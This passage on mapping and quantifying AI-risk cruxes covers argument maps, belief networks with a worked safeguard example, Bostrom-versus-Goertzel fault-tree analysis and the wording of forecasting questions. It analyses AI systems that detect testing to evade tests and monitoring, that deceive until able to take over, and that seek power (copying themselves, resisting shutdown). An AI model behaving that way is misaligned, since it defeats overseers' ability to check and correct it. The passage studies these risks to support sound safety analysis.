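Most of the evidence that argument mapping works comes from critical thinking courses. Students typically read a short text and map its argument, which van Gelder says can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers. He pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that tested students before and after, and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors, the average gain was 0.85, enough to move an average student above about 80% of the class's starting scores.

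Students improve a little anyway, by about 0.11 standard deviations per college semester. Critical thinking courses of all kinds produce an average gain of 0.34 according to one meta-analysis that van Gelder cites, and 0.30 according to a later one summarised by Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023). On these figures, mapping courses produce at least twice the usual gain.

However, the comparison is between different studies with different students. Van Gelder wrote that nobody had yet run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or to a similar course without mapping. Many of the 26 studies were also unpublished, and van Gelder had helped devise the Melbourne method that several of them tested. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) had earlier acknowledged that outside attempts to test the method usually failed to match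 its results. He said this was because they left out essential parts of the method, above all a great deal of practice.

This is plausible, since the more intensive courses did better. But it also suggests that practice and feedback may account for much of the gain, and the diagrams for less. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* likewise found the largest improvements mainly in courses built around computer-assisted mapping, but it notes that two meta-analyses suggest the most effective method may be having a specially trained instructor teach critical thinking as part of another subject.

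All these figures measure reasoning skill. A student who gets better at analysing an unfamiliar text won't necessarily get better at finding where they and an opponent disagree, or become more willing to change their mind. A direct test would randomly assign pairs of people who disagree about AI risk to draw a map together or to talk for the same length of time. Researchers could then compare whether each person can correctly state the other's crux, and whether either person's estimate of the risk has changed.

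### Why maps are hard to use

Maps quickly become too crowded to read. The text that accompanies the 2019 diagram discusses 15 hypotheses, which make 105 possible pairs. A reader who suggested another arrow was told that the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean that two claims are unrelated, that they are weakly related, or that nobody considered the connection. Another reader couldn't see why there was no arrow from AI services to correcting course, since better tools ought to help people correct mistakes.

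The arrows that were included could be puzzling too. When asked a few months later why one arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically, its creator could only guess at the original reason. Explaining every link in a sentence would prevent this but make the map even longer.

Maps also go out of date. By October 2021, the reader who had been analysing companies was asking whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's plans. General-purpose language models have since taken on many jobs that might have gone to separate specialised systems, so a reader today would have to add that evidence before answering the diagram's questions. Using AI to write the pages makes updates cheap (a basic page on Longterm Wiki costs $3 to $6) but doesn't guarantee them. In February 2026, the wiki's schedule listed a page on untraceable misuse of AI as 49 weeks overdue and its page on misuse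 cruxes as a week overdue.

The words used in a map can favour one side before anyone has drawn a link. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that people harmed by a biased policing system don't have a safety problem. They also object to "alignment" because it suggests that there is one well-defined thing for an AI to line up with, when people's goals, interests and values may conflict. In some parts of their diagram, Cottier and Shah used "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do what its overseer intends, and in others to mean getting it to try. Critics who mainly ask who gets to be the overseer have no obvious place on the diagram to put that question.

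Such a critic may look like a sceptic on a map of extinction risk while sharing many other views with people who worry about that risk. Bristow and colleagues argue that people who focus on present harms and people who focus on extinction often support the same regulations, and that there are many more than two camps. It would help if each side wrote its own nodes and confirmed that the finished map reflects its view. Some disputes may need two maps, because the sides disagree about which conclusion belongs at the top.

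Even when a map is current and everyone accepts its wording, it usually doesn't show how much each link matters. On the map of Mei and Jonas's disagreement, an objection that would lower Jonas's confidence from 95% to 94% would look the same as one that would lower it to 20%. Adding numbers is the obvious remedy, but it is easy to do badly. Engineers have a similar problem with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as an aircraft is safe. Rushby (2017) describes how two NASA researchers examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in these arguments and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the proposals' own examples.

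## Adding probabilities with influence diagrams and belief networks

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, uses probabilities to show how much each link in an argument matters. Each node is an uncertain event, such as a developer's tests missing a dangerous system. Arrows run into a node from its parents, which are the nodes its probability directly depends on. A table gives the node's probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. The arrows can't form a loop, so no event can depend on itself.

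An influence diagram adds decisions, which people choose instead of estimating. It can also include how good or bad each outcome would be.

### Two safeguards with the same weakness

Suppose a developer has unknowingly built a dangerous AI system and could catch it through tests before release or monitoring afterwards. A system that can tell when people are checking on it might get past both, so the network has an arrow from that ability to each safeguard.

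| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system can tell when people are checking on it | 20% |
| Tests miss the danger | 90% if it can tell, 10% if it can't |
| Monitoring misses the danger | 80% if it can tell, 5% if it can't |

By the branch rule, the tests have a 26% chance of missing the danger and the monitoring has a 20% chance. Someone who treated the two failures as independent would multiply these figures and conclude that both safeguards fail 5.2% of the time. The correct calculation takes each branch separately:

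P(both miss) = 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.144 + 0.004 = 14.8%

The right answer is nearly three times as high because the failures tend to happen together. About 97% of the cases where both failures happen involve a system that can detect when people are checking.

The mistake can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the developer could buy better monitoring that would miss 40% of these systems instead of 80%. The chance of a double failure would fall from 14.8% to 7.6%. Someone who assumed independence would expect it to fall only from 5.2% to 3.1%, and might decide the improvement wasn't worth the money.

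*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Checking every pair of inputs for such connections takes a lot of work, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

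### How a changed belief passes through the network

If the dangerous system passes its tests, it is more likely to be able to tell when people are checking. The tests miss the danger 26% of the time overall, and 18% of the time they miss it and the system has this ability. A pass therefore raises the probability that the system has the ability from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%. This raises the chance that monitoring will also miss the danger from 20% to 57%, even though nobody has learned anything about the monitoring itself.

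If researchers then established directly that the system had the ability, the chance that monitoring would miss the danger would be 80%, regardless of the test results. Test results change the estimated chance of a miss only because they are evidence about whether the system has the ability.

Networks can also help the forecaster from earlier who favours strict AI rules but would take their passage as a sign that AI has become alarming. She draws an arrow from "AI has become alarming" to "the government passes strict rules". When she hears that the rules have passed, she uses this arrow to update her view of how alarming AI has become. When she advises the government on whether to pass them, she removes the arrow, because her advice doesn't make AI more alarming. She can then calculate the effect of the rules alone.

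### Ranking the nodes as cruxes

Sensitivity analysis means varying one figure at a time and recording how much the final answer changes. In the table below, the low and high figures are the lowest and highest that someone considers reasonable.

| Figure changed | Low | High | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can tell when people are checking | 5% | 60% | 4.1% to 43.4% |
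| Monitoring misses the danger, if it can tell | 50% | 95% | 9.4% to 17.5% |
| Tests miss the danger, if it can tell | 60% | 99% | 10.0% to 16.2% |
| Monitoring misses the danger, if it can't tell | 1% | 20% | 14.5% to 16.0% |
| Tests miss the danger, if it can't tell | 2% | 30% | 14.5% to 15.6% |

The largest crux by far is whether the system can tell when people are checking it. How well the safeguards work against a system without this ability hardly matters, so two people who disagree about that question can leave it unresolved.

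The ranking depends on the ranges as well as the network. If everyone agreed that the chance of the ability was between 18% and 22%, the answer would vary only from 13.4% to 16.2%, and the ability would drop to third place. Someone looking for a crux between two people should therefore use their two estimates as the low and high figures.

Changing one figure at a time also misses how figures combine. In the earlier example, the two parts of Ana and Dan's disagreement added up to more than their gap of 9.45 percentage points. A figure's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over every order in which the figures could change. Ana closes 7 points of the gap if she adopts Dan's chance of C first and 3.1 if she adopts it second, an average of 5.05. Adopting his conditional risks closes 4.4 points on average, so the two shares add up to 9.45. This way of dividing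 the gap is only a convention, but it treats both figures alike. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested checking whether such rankings stay the same when different people supply the numbers.

### Why the tables become too large

Each safeguard in the example has one yes-or-no parent, so its table needs two numbers. If the tests' chance of missing the danger also depended on whether the developer was in a hurry and whether outside inspectors took part, the table would need eight numbers, one for each combination of answers. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of combinations, so a node with n such parents needs 2 to the power n numbers. A node with ten would need 1,024, far more than any expert could estimate thoughtfully.

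A network still needs far fewer numbers than a list of every possible future. Twenty yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,048,576 ways, but if no event has more than three parents, a network can describe them all with at most 160 numbers. It needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one event does not depend directly on another. Removing arrows just to keep the tables manageable may therefore bring back the independence error that the network was supposed to prevent.

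One remedy is to group the parents. Splitting ten factors between two intermediate nodes, with five parents each, would reduce the 1,024 numbers to 68. But the network could then no longer represent a danger that arises only when a particular factor from one group occurs together with a particular factor from the other.

These diagrams also cannot contain loops, which makes feedback hard to represent. For example, accidents may lead to regulation that prevents further accidents, and the lack of accidents may then lead people to relax the regulation. A modeller can represent this by drawing a separate copy of each node for every year, but each copy needs its own numbers.

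### Comparing Bostrom with Goertzel

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined influence diagrams with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power plants. In this case the accident was a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that had emerged from an AI repeatedly improving itself. It required six conditions:

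1. This route to superintelligence is possible.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. They fail to contain it.
4. They fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

The model also contained five kinds of intervention, including review boards for risky research and confinement (restrictions built into an AI to limit its effect on the outside world). Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would require much more research.

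Barrett and Baum weren't sure how some of the events in their tree combined. For example, the tree includes safety measures taken before an AI starts improving itself and measures taken while it does so. They marked the connection "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether disaster would require both sets of measures to fail or only one. If each set has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 9% when both must fail and 51% when one failure is enough. Two people could agree on both probabilities but give very different estimates of the risk because they disagree about the structure.

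Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the same tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They identified three disagreements:

- Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thought that keeping up such a deception would be too hard for an AI less intelligent than humans, so people would notice its bad values in time.
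- Bostrom thought it would be very difficult to give an AI values that humans consider desirable. Goertzel thought it would be harder than teaching it most other things, but not extraordinarily hard.
- Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had. Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on similar values, which could be better for humans than the ones they started with.

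Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities for conditions 3, 4 and 5, and set the other three to 100% for convenience. Applying the logarithm method to their figures shows how much each disagreement contributes to the gap.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 11% |
| They fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 50% |
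| It doesn't make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 39% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | 100% |

Baum and colleagues inferred these figures from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, with little effort and mainly for illustration, and warned that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Goertzel commented on a draft, but the paper doesn't report what probabilities he would have given. The shares are therefore a hypothesis to put to both men. If the shares are right, Bostrom and Goertzel should spend little time on whether an AI could hide its intentions, although that is the most vivid of their three disagreements.

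Baum and colleagues also combined the two positions. They gave more weight to Goertzel on the first two questions and to Bostrom on the third, because they found those positions more convincing, and arrived at 25%. They thought this was probably too high, because people might never build an AI that could start the process.

The model is more useful for examining a policy that affects two conditions. Bostrom favoured keeping an advanced AI project isolated, while Goertzel thought an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people while it developed. Baum and colleagues point out that confinement makes an AI easier to contain but may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose confinement lowers the chance that containment fails by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of unsafe goals to 95%. With Bostrom's figures the risk falls from 51% to 36%, but with Goertzel's it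 rises from 10% to 14%. They could therefore agree on what confinement does and still have good reason to disagree about using it.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to turn the 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses into a network that could calculate probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), its summary report, describes these modules:

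- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
- routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all human intellectual work)
- how quickly AI's abilities might then grow, including through self-improvement
- whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own
- how different kinds of safety research would affect the outcome
- ways in which people could lose control

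A belief can affect several modules. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent influences whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how quickly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

The arrows in the model show which information is relevant to which estimate, and don't always represent causes. The model can therefore include arguments by analogy, such as using evidence from human evolution about how fast AI could improve. But nobody can use it to estimate the effect of a policy without first working out which arrows are causal.

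*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes the team's plan to collect probabilities from experts once the structure was ready. Software would repeatedly draw values at random from the experts' estimates and record how often each outcome occurred. But the paper argues against asking for numbers before checking that experts understand the questions the same way. They may disagree about what "high-level machine intelligence" means, or doubt that the concept is valid. If only people who already worry about a problem know the term for it, only they can answer questions that use the term, which will bias the results.

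The team's solution was pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks them to group the cards in a useful way, explaining their reasons as they go. The expert can duplicate cards or add new ones. The groupings may show that two experts who appear to disagree about an event's probability understand the event differently. As of 2021, the team had tested the method only internally and hadn't found a way to summarise the results.

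David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, also hoped to get expert feedback by publishing the model as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. About four years later, the site listed 26 comments on the eight posts, with none on four of them. Readers could also comment elsewhere, but this is little feedback for such a large model. The 2022 report describes software that can incorporate probabilities, so most of the model's numbers had still not been added.

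### The 2023 version of Carlsmith's argument

In 2023 the project produced a much smaller model that anyone could run in a web browser. Its builders used Analytica, a program for making influence diagrams, and started from Carlsmith's six premises. Users set a slider for each premise, and the model's main output was the probability of an existential catastrophe. Users could also compare their answers with those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

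One of the two features the builders added to Carlsmith's multiplication was an "outside view", which covers broad considerations such as the fate of species that meet a more intelligent one. Users choose how much weight to give it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% on Carlsmith's argument and 1% on the outside view. The combined estimate is 4% if they give Carlsmith's argument three times as much weight, and 3% if they weight the two equally.

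The other feature represented disagreement among the reviewers. The software fitted a curve to the spread of their answers on each premise and carried this spread through to the final result. The median of the reviewers' totals was 9.15%, but in one of the model's graphs, half of the resulting distribution was below 1%. This is probably because a single very low answer pulls down the whole product, as it did in Bates's results.

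Fellows on an AI safety research programme discussed the model at a workshop, and most of their criticisms concerned its structure. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage to include, because an AI might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment is hard, into two questions: how likely people are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. The model's six sliders cannot properly represent a case in which some developers succeed, others fail, and the aligned systems help defend against the misaligned ones.

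The group also pointed out that rapid social or technological change could cause a catastrophe even if no AI sought power. Some suggested giving the outside view as much weight as Carlsmith's argument. But they thought the argument's structure was biased towards optimism, because survival requires only one premise to fail. These criticisms would move the estimate in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether a better model would give a higher or lower figure.

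### Using language models to build the network

Carlsmith spent months working out his argument by hand. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract probabilistic models of such arguments from ordinary text. The system first turns the text into an argument map, an indented outline of claims with each claim's causes or reasons listed beneath it. Adding probabilities to the outline turns it into a network that users can explore on screen.

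Converting texts into belief networks could make it easier to compare many writers, but most texts don't contain enough numbers. If each of Carlsmith's six premises depends on all the earlier ones, the network needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 numbers, and Carlsmith supplies six. Filling in the other 57 with zeros would rule out accidental releases and the other exceptions for which he would add a percentage point or two. Using a language model's guesses instead would add estimates that he never gave.

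Anyone building a network also needs to check its wording and numbers against the original argument. The thesis's second chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists Carlsmith's six probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives their product as about 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%. Several of the figures differ from Carlsmith's own, and so do the premises. The chapter attributes its version to the MTAIR report's summary of Carlsmith's argument. The list is part of the background discussion, not a test of the software.

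Any test of accuracy should score the claims, arrows and probabilities separately, since a system could find every claim and still connect them wrongly. Even a perfect score would show only that the network matches the text. Someone using the network to find cruxes would still have to ask the writer whether changing a particular probability would change their view.

### Smaller networks for narrower risks

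The main proposals since then have focused on risks with more data, particularly AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by several of the researchers who later reported on the 2026 workshop, proposes exploring the use of belief networks to set risk thresholds. It leaves open whether several networks or one large network would work better, but assumes early work will focus on small or medium-sized networks that answer a few narrow questions. A government might use such a network to decide when the risk from a new model is high enough to require an audit or delay its release.

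A rival approach, which a team at the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, starts with specific attack scenarios. According to Jackson and colleagues, it estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Historical data provide a baseline for attacks without AI, and experts then judge how much an AI's score on hacking tests should change each figure.

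The team also tried asking language models to play the part of experts. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but it relies on AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. Workshop participants were divided about it.

Researchers can test some parts of these models by experiment. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI, compare their success rate with that of a group without it, and check whether the difference matches the model's estimate for that step. No similar experiment can test the probability of permanent human disempowerment.

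The participants doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate when there is so little data. Many also expected the field to need several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks but the same result for which defence would reduce it most, which may be all that someone choosing between the defences needs to know. If the models also give different results for the best defence, comparing their assumptions may reveal a crux.

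It is also unclear whether any of these models gives better estimates than asking experts about the outcome directly. An expert who has used a new AI system may know a lot about what it could do in an attack, and most of that knowledge won't fit into a table based on two test scores.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

All the tables so far contain single probabilities, which Lohn argues hide too much when people know very little. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of visible sides that have one. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence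 doesn't rule out, is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is due to ignorance and narrows as people see more sides.

In the earlier three-part split, belief is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, and plausibility is one minus the certainty that it won't. The two hypothetical people with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% both had a belief of 0.05%, but plausibility was about 50% for the first and 99.85% for the second.

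Combining people's answers is harder. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on whether the rest of each expert's view is ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Conflict is the weight on cases where one expert is certain of a catastrophe and the other is certain there won't be one. If neither admits any ignorance, that weight is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

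| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The same two statements can thus produce a belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers and talk to each other. Lohn describes another rule for experts who share their evidence.

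A more basic problem is that people still have to make decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If the estimated range is 10% to 40%, the safeguard is worth buying at any figure in the range. If the range is 3% to 32%, whoever decides has to act as if the chance were above or below 5%. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* argues that AI policy decisions in general already imply probabilities, so it is better to state them openly, together with how uncertain they are.

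Lohn's practical advice is compatible with this. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to ask, and even if nobody combines the answers with a formula, they could show whether two people disagree about the evidence or about how much anyone knows.

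### Who has used these models

The people who disagree about AI risk have rarely supplied the probabilities for these models themselves. Barrett and Baum left theirs without numbers, and Baum and colleagues guessed the probabilities that Bostrom and Goertzel would give. The 2023 model used estimates that reviewers had given for Carlsmith's report. Nobody appears to have used any of these models to narrow the gap between two opponents' estimates, or to have recorded people's estimates before and after they tried one.

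The 2023 model's builders gave a better example from another field. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model that set out the options and assumptions, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California passed it into law. This is the builders' own account, and the organisations were deciding about structures that already existed. But it suggests that opponents can benefit from a model when they use it together to make a particular decision.

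The larger models of AI risk also took a lot of work. At least 16 people contributed to the MTAIR project. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its own staff's work for a year, the others volunteered, and a charitable fund later supported some of the team. Anyone who wanted to edit the full model needed an expensive software licence. Two people looking for a crux can start with a far smaller model. The network with two safeguards needs only five numbers from each person, so Mei and Jonas could fill it in over lunch and see which number accounts for most of their disagreement.

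## Writing a forecasting question that still measures the crux

Mei and Jonas may agree that their dispute depends on whether AI systems can tell tests from real use, and still argue in 2030 about whether this turned out to be true. To avoid that, they have to agree now on what would settle it. They can do this by operationalizing the vague claim, which means rewriting it as a question with a date and rules for deciding the answer. Rewriting always changes the claim a little, and a careless writer can end up with a question that is easy to answer but has little to do with the crux.

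### From "AI will seek power" to a question

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the crux and why it matters to the larger claim.
2. Name something that people could observe if the crux were true.
3. Set a threshold and a date.
4. Name the judge and the evidence the judge may use.
5. List cases that would wrongly count as a yes, and cases that would wrongly count as a no.
6. Change the wording to deal with those cases, then look for new ones.
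7. Test the question on readers who disagree about the crux.

The claim that AI will seek power is central to Carlsmith's argument. The crux is whether advanced systems will try to gain resources or avoid shutdown in ways that nobody intended. The two sides don't disagree about cases like a trading program that seeks money because its owner told it to.

People might observe this in a laboratory test, in what a system does at work, or in how its developer reacts. One question in the 2023 trial by Rosenberg and colleagues used the developer's reaction, asking participants to forecast whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it had shown any of seven kinds of power-seeking behaviour. These included taking over a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, interfering with weapons, hacking, and evading developers' attempts to restrain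 it. The question counted only systems that cost at least $10 million to develop.

The developer's reaction is sensible to look for, because a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive system over something trivial. But the wording doesn't specify a judge, and applying the fifth step reveals several problems.

| Case | Answer under the 2023 wording | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| A model opens a crypto wallet while doing a customer's trading, and the developer later retires it to save money | Arguably yes | No |
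| Testers tell a model to break into a practice network, and the developer deletes it afterwards | Arguably yes | No |
| A model copies itself to an outside server against instructions, and the developer retrains it and keeps using it | Probably no | Yes |
| A model that cost $1 million tries to stop people from deleting it | No | Yes |
| A developer destroys a model for hiding money and tells nobody | No, because nobody finds out | Yes |

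The first two cases get in because the developer only has to act after the behaviour, and not because of it. A better draft would drop the developer's reaction and the cost:

*By 31 December 2030, will at least two of three named judges conclude from published evidence that an AI system in ordinary use tried to obtain money, computing power or access that neither its developer nor its user had authorised, or tried to prevent people from shutting it down?*

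Each side could pick one judge, and those two could pick the third. This deals with the first four cases but creates a new one, in which a faulty program keeps ordering computing time because it has misread a message. To rule this out, the writer could require the system to have tried at least two different ways around a restriction. No wording can deal with the last case, where the answer will be no because companies hide such incidents, so forecasters have to allow for that.

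Finally, the writer gives the question and the list of cases to people from both sides, who answer separately. If they disagree about whether a case counts, the wording needs more work. Each person should also describe the event they think is most likely to produce a yes, and estimate the risk of catastrophe after each answer. If neither answer would change anyone's estimate, the question doesn't measure the crux, however precise it is.

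It is better to do all this before anyone starts forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues' trial began in April 2023, and in May they were still adding rules to a question about disasters caused by AI. They had to explain that a fall in a company's market value wasn't "damage", and that drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't count because similar violence could have happened without the AI. A terrorist using AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon would count.

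### How closely the answer follows the crux

Proxy validity is how well the answer to a resolvable question tracks the crux it stands for. It depends on how likely a yes is if the crux is true and how likely it is if the crux is false. The further apart these two probabilities are, the more evidence the answer provides about the crux.

Suppose Ana's crux is now that advanced AI will seek power, and her figures are the same as before: a 30% chance that it is true, and a risk of catastrophe of 40% if it is and 5% if it isn't, or 15.5% overall. After a yes, Bayes' rule gives her new probability for the crux:

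P(crux | yes) = P(yes | crux) × P(crux) / P(yes)

Her new estimate of the risk is then 5% plus 35% of that probability. This assumes the answer matters to her only as evidence about the crux. The table compares three wordings.

| Wording | Chance of yes if the crux is true | Chance of yes if it is false | Ana's risk after a yes | Ana's risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 10% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
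| Too easy to satisfy | 95% | 80% | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Too hard to satisfy | 5% | 0.1% | 38.4% | 15.1% |

With the second wording, Ana will probably get a yes and learn almost nothing from it. With the third, a yes would shift her estimate a lot, but she gives it less than a 2% chance. Even with the best wording, the answer can't move her estimate above 40% or below 5%.

### Five wordings of a similar worry

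Participants in the trial by Rosenberg and colleagues answered several questions related to power-seeking, so the wordings can be compared. All figures are medians, and "risk" means the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
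| at least four peer-reviewed examples show AI models pursuing convergent subgoals? | 65% | 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.10% |
| 40% of a panel of biologists, anthropologists and other scientists agree that most intelligent agents would pursue such subgoals? | 50% | 30% | 21% / 21% | 0.13% / 0.11% |
| a leading model show that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period? | 15% | 5% | 18% / 21.3% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
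| developers try to disable a $10 million system after it seeks power? | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| evaluators find that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

Convergent subgoals are the intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Both camps thought the theory was important to the risk, but the median participant in each said that neither answer to the question about peer-reviewed examples would change their estimate. (The sceptics' figures differ slightly because each is a separate median and may come from a different person.) One participant wrote that such examples wouldn't be very difficult to produce. Another had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. A third said the forecast depended so heavily on who decided what counted as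 a demonstration that it was "essentially meaningless".

"Too easy" can't be the whole explanation, because the median sceptic gave the question only a 14% chance of resolving yes. The third participant's complaint is probably just as important. Passing peer review means that a few referees found a paper acceptable, and the paper could be about a toy program in a simulated maze.

The panel of scientists has a different problem. Its answer would show what people in other fields think of a theory about AI, and participants had no particular reason to believe those people would know whether the theory is right.

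Oddly, a yes to the question about deception would leave the median concerned participant slightly less worried than a no. Some may have reasoned that if researchers can demonstrate the ability to deceive, they have caught it in time. Several concerned participants gave that reason on the question about evaluators, while others expected a yes to mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. When an answer is both good and bad news, people's estimates of the risk may barely change even though they care a lot about the subject.

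The last two questions did better with the sceptics or the concerned group because a yes would require an event in the real world, or in a test very like it. A writer who had tried only the first two wordings might have concluded that power-seeking wasn't a crux for anyone.

### Questions that measured something else

AI's effect on the economy often comes up in arguments about its risks, so participants also forecast whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of each camp saw no connection with AI risk. Some pointed out that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since US growth had exceeded that every year from 1997 to 2000. One said that even if AI caused the growth, it could be a good sign, because the systems must behave well enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because they must be powerful.

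Raising the threshold removes the first problem. Another question asked whether world output would, in some year up to 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count. The rules also exclude anything produced by AI that humans don't control, so a yes is partly a sign of safety because it could happen only if people were still in charge. One concerned participant would put the risk at perhaps 25% after a yes, reasoning that humanity would have survived a year in which superintelligent AI almost certainly existed.

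The choice of judge can also change what a question measures. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned team would resolve the question of whether the alignment problem would have a theoretical solution by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the answers may mostly reflect how far participants trusted those experts. A solution would greatly reduce the concerned group's estimate but leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics may have thought a solution would make no difference, or they may have doubted that a panel picked by their opponents could recognise one.

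For a question about whether the US government would adopt a set of AI policies, forecasters recommended in equal numbers by the two camps would decide any doubtful case. This arrangement is better because it takes little effort, and if a sceptic says a yes wouldn't change her mind, her reason can't be that her opponents chose the judges.

### Different events behind the same "yes"

Alex Lawsen, who commented on Rosenberg and colleagues' report, pointed out that people's expectations about AI affect how they imagine a question coming true. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a program that meets the question's rules on a technicality.

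Two people who disagree only about which events are likely could then appear to disagree about what follows from resistance to shutdown, as Ana and Carla disagreed about what would follow from C. Suppose both would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% after the trivial event and 30% after the serious one. The worried person thinks a yes would have a 70% chance of coming from the serious event, so she puts the risk after a yes at 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 2% = 21.6%. The sceptic thinks that chance is only 5%, which gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. Their estimates differ even though they would react identically to whichever event happened.

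One remedy is to split the question into grades, such as resistance that a developer ends within an hour and resistance that lasts for weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues think better wording can reduce the problem but not remove it.

Their question about disasters caused by AI can resolve yes for a wide range of events. They summarise it as two events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people, but the full rules also count financial damage. The first event must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second, within three years, must kill 100,000 or do $10 billion. These thresholds equate $100,000 of damage with one death, so two expensive software failures that hurt nobody could produce a yes.

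When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on this question, their median estimate of the risk if it resolved yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The extra rules added in May may account for some of the change, but an answer that changes this much between two attempts is weak evidence of someone's crux.

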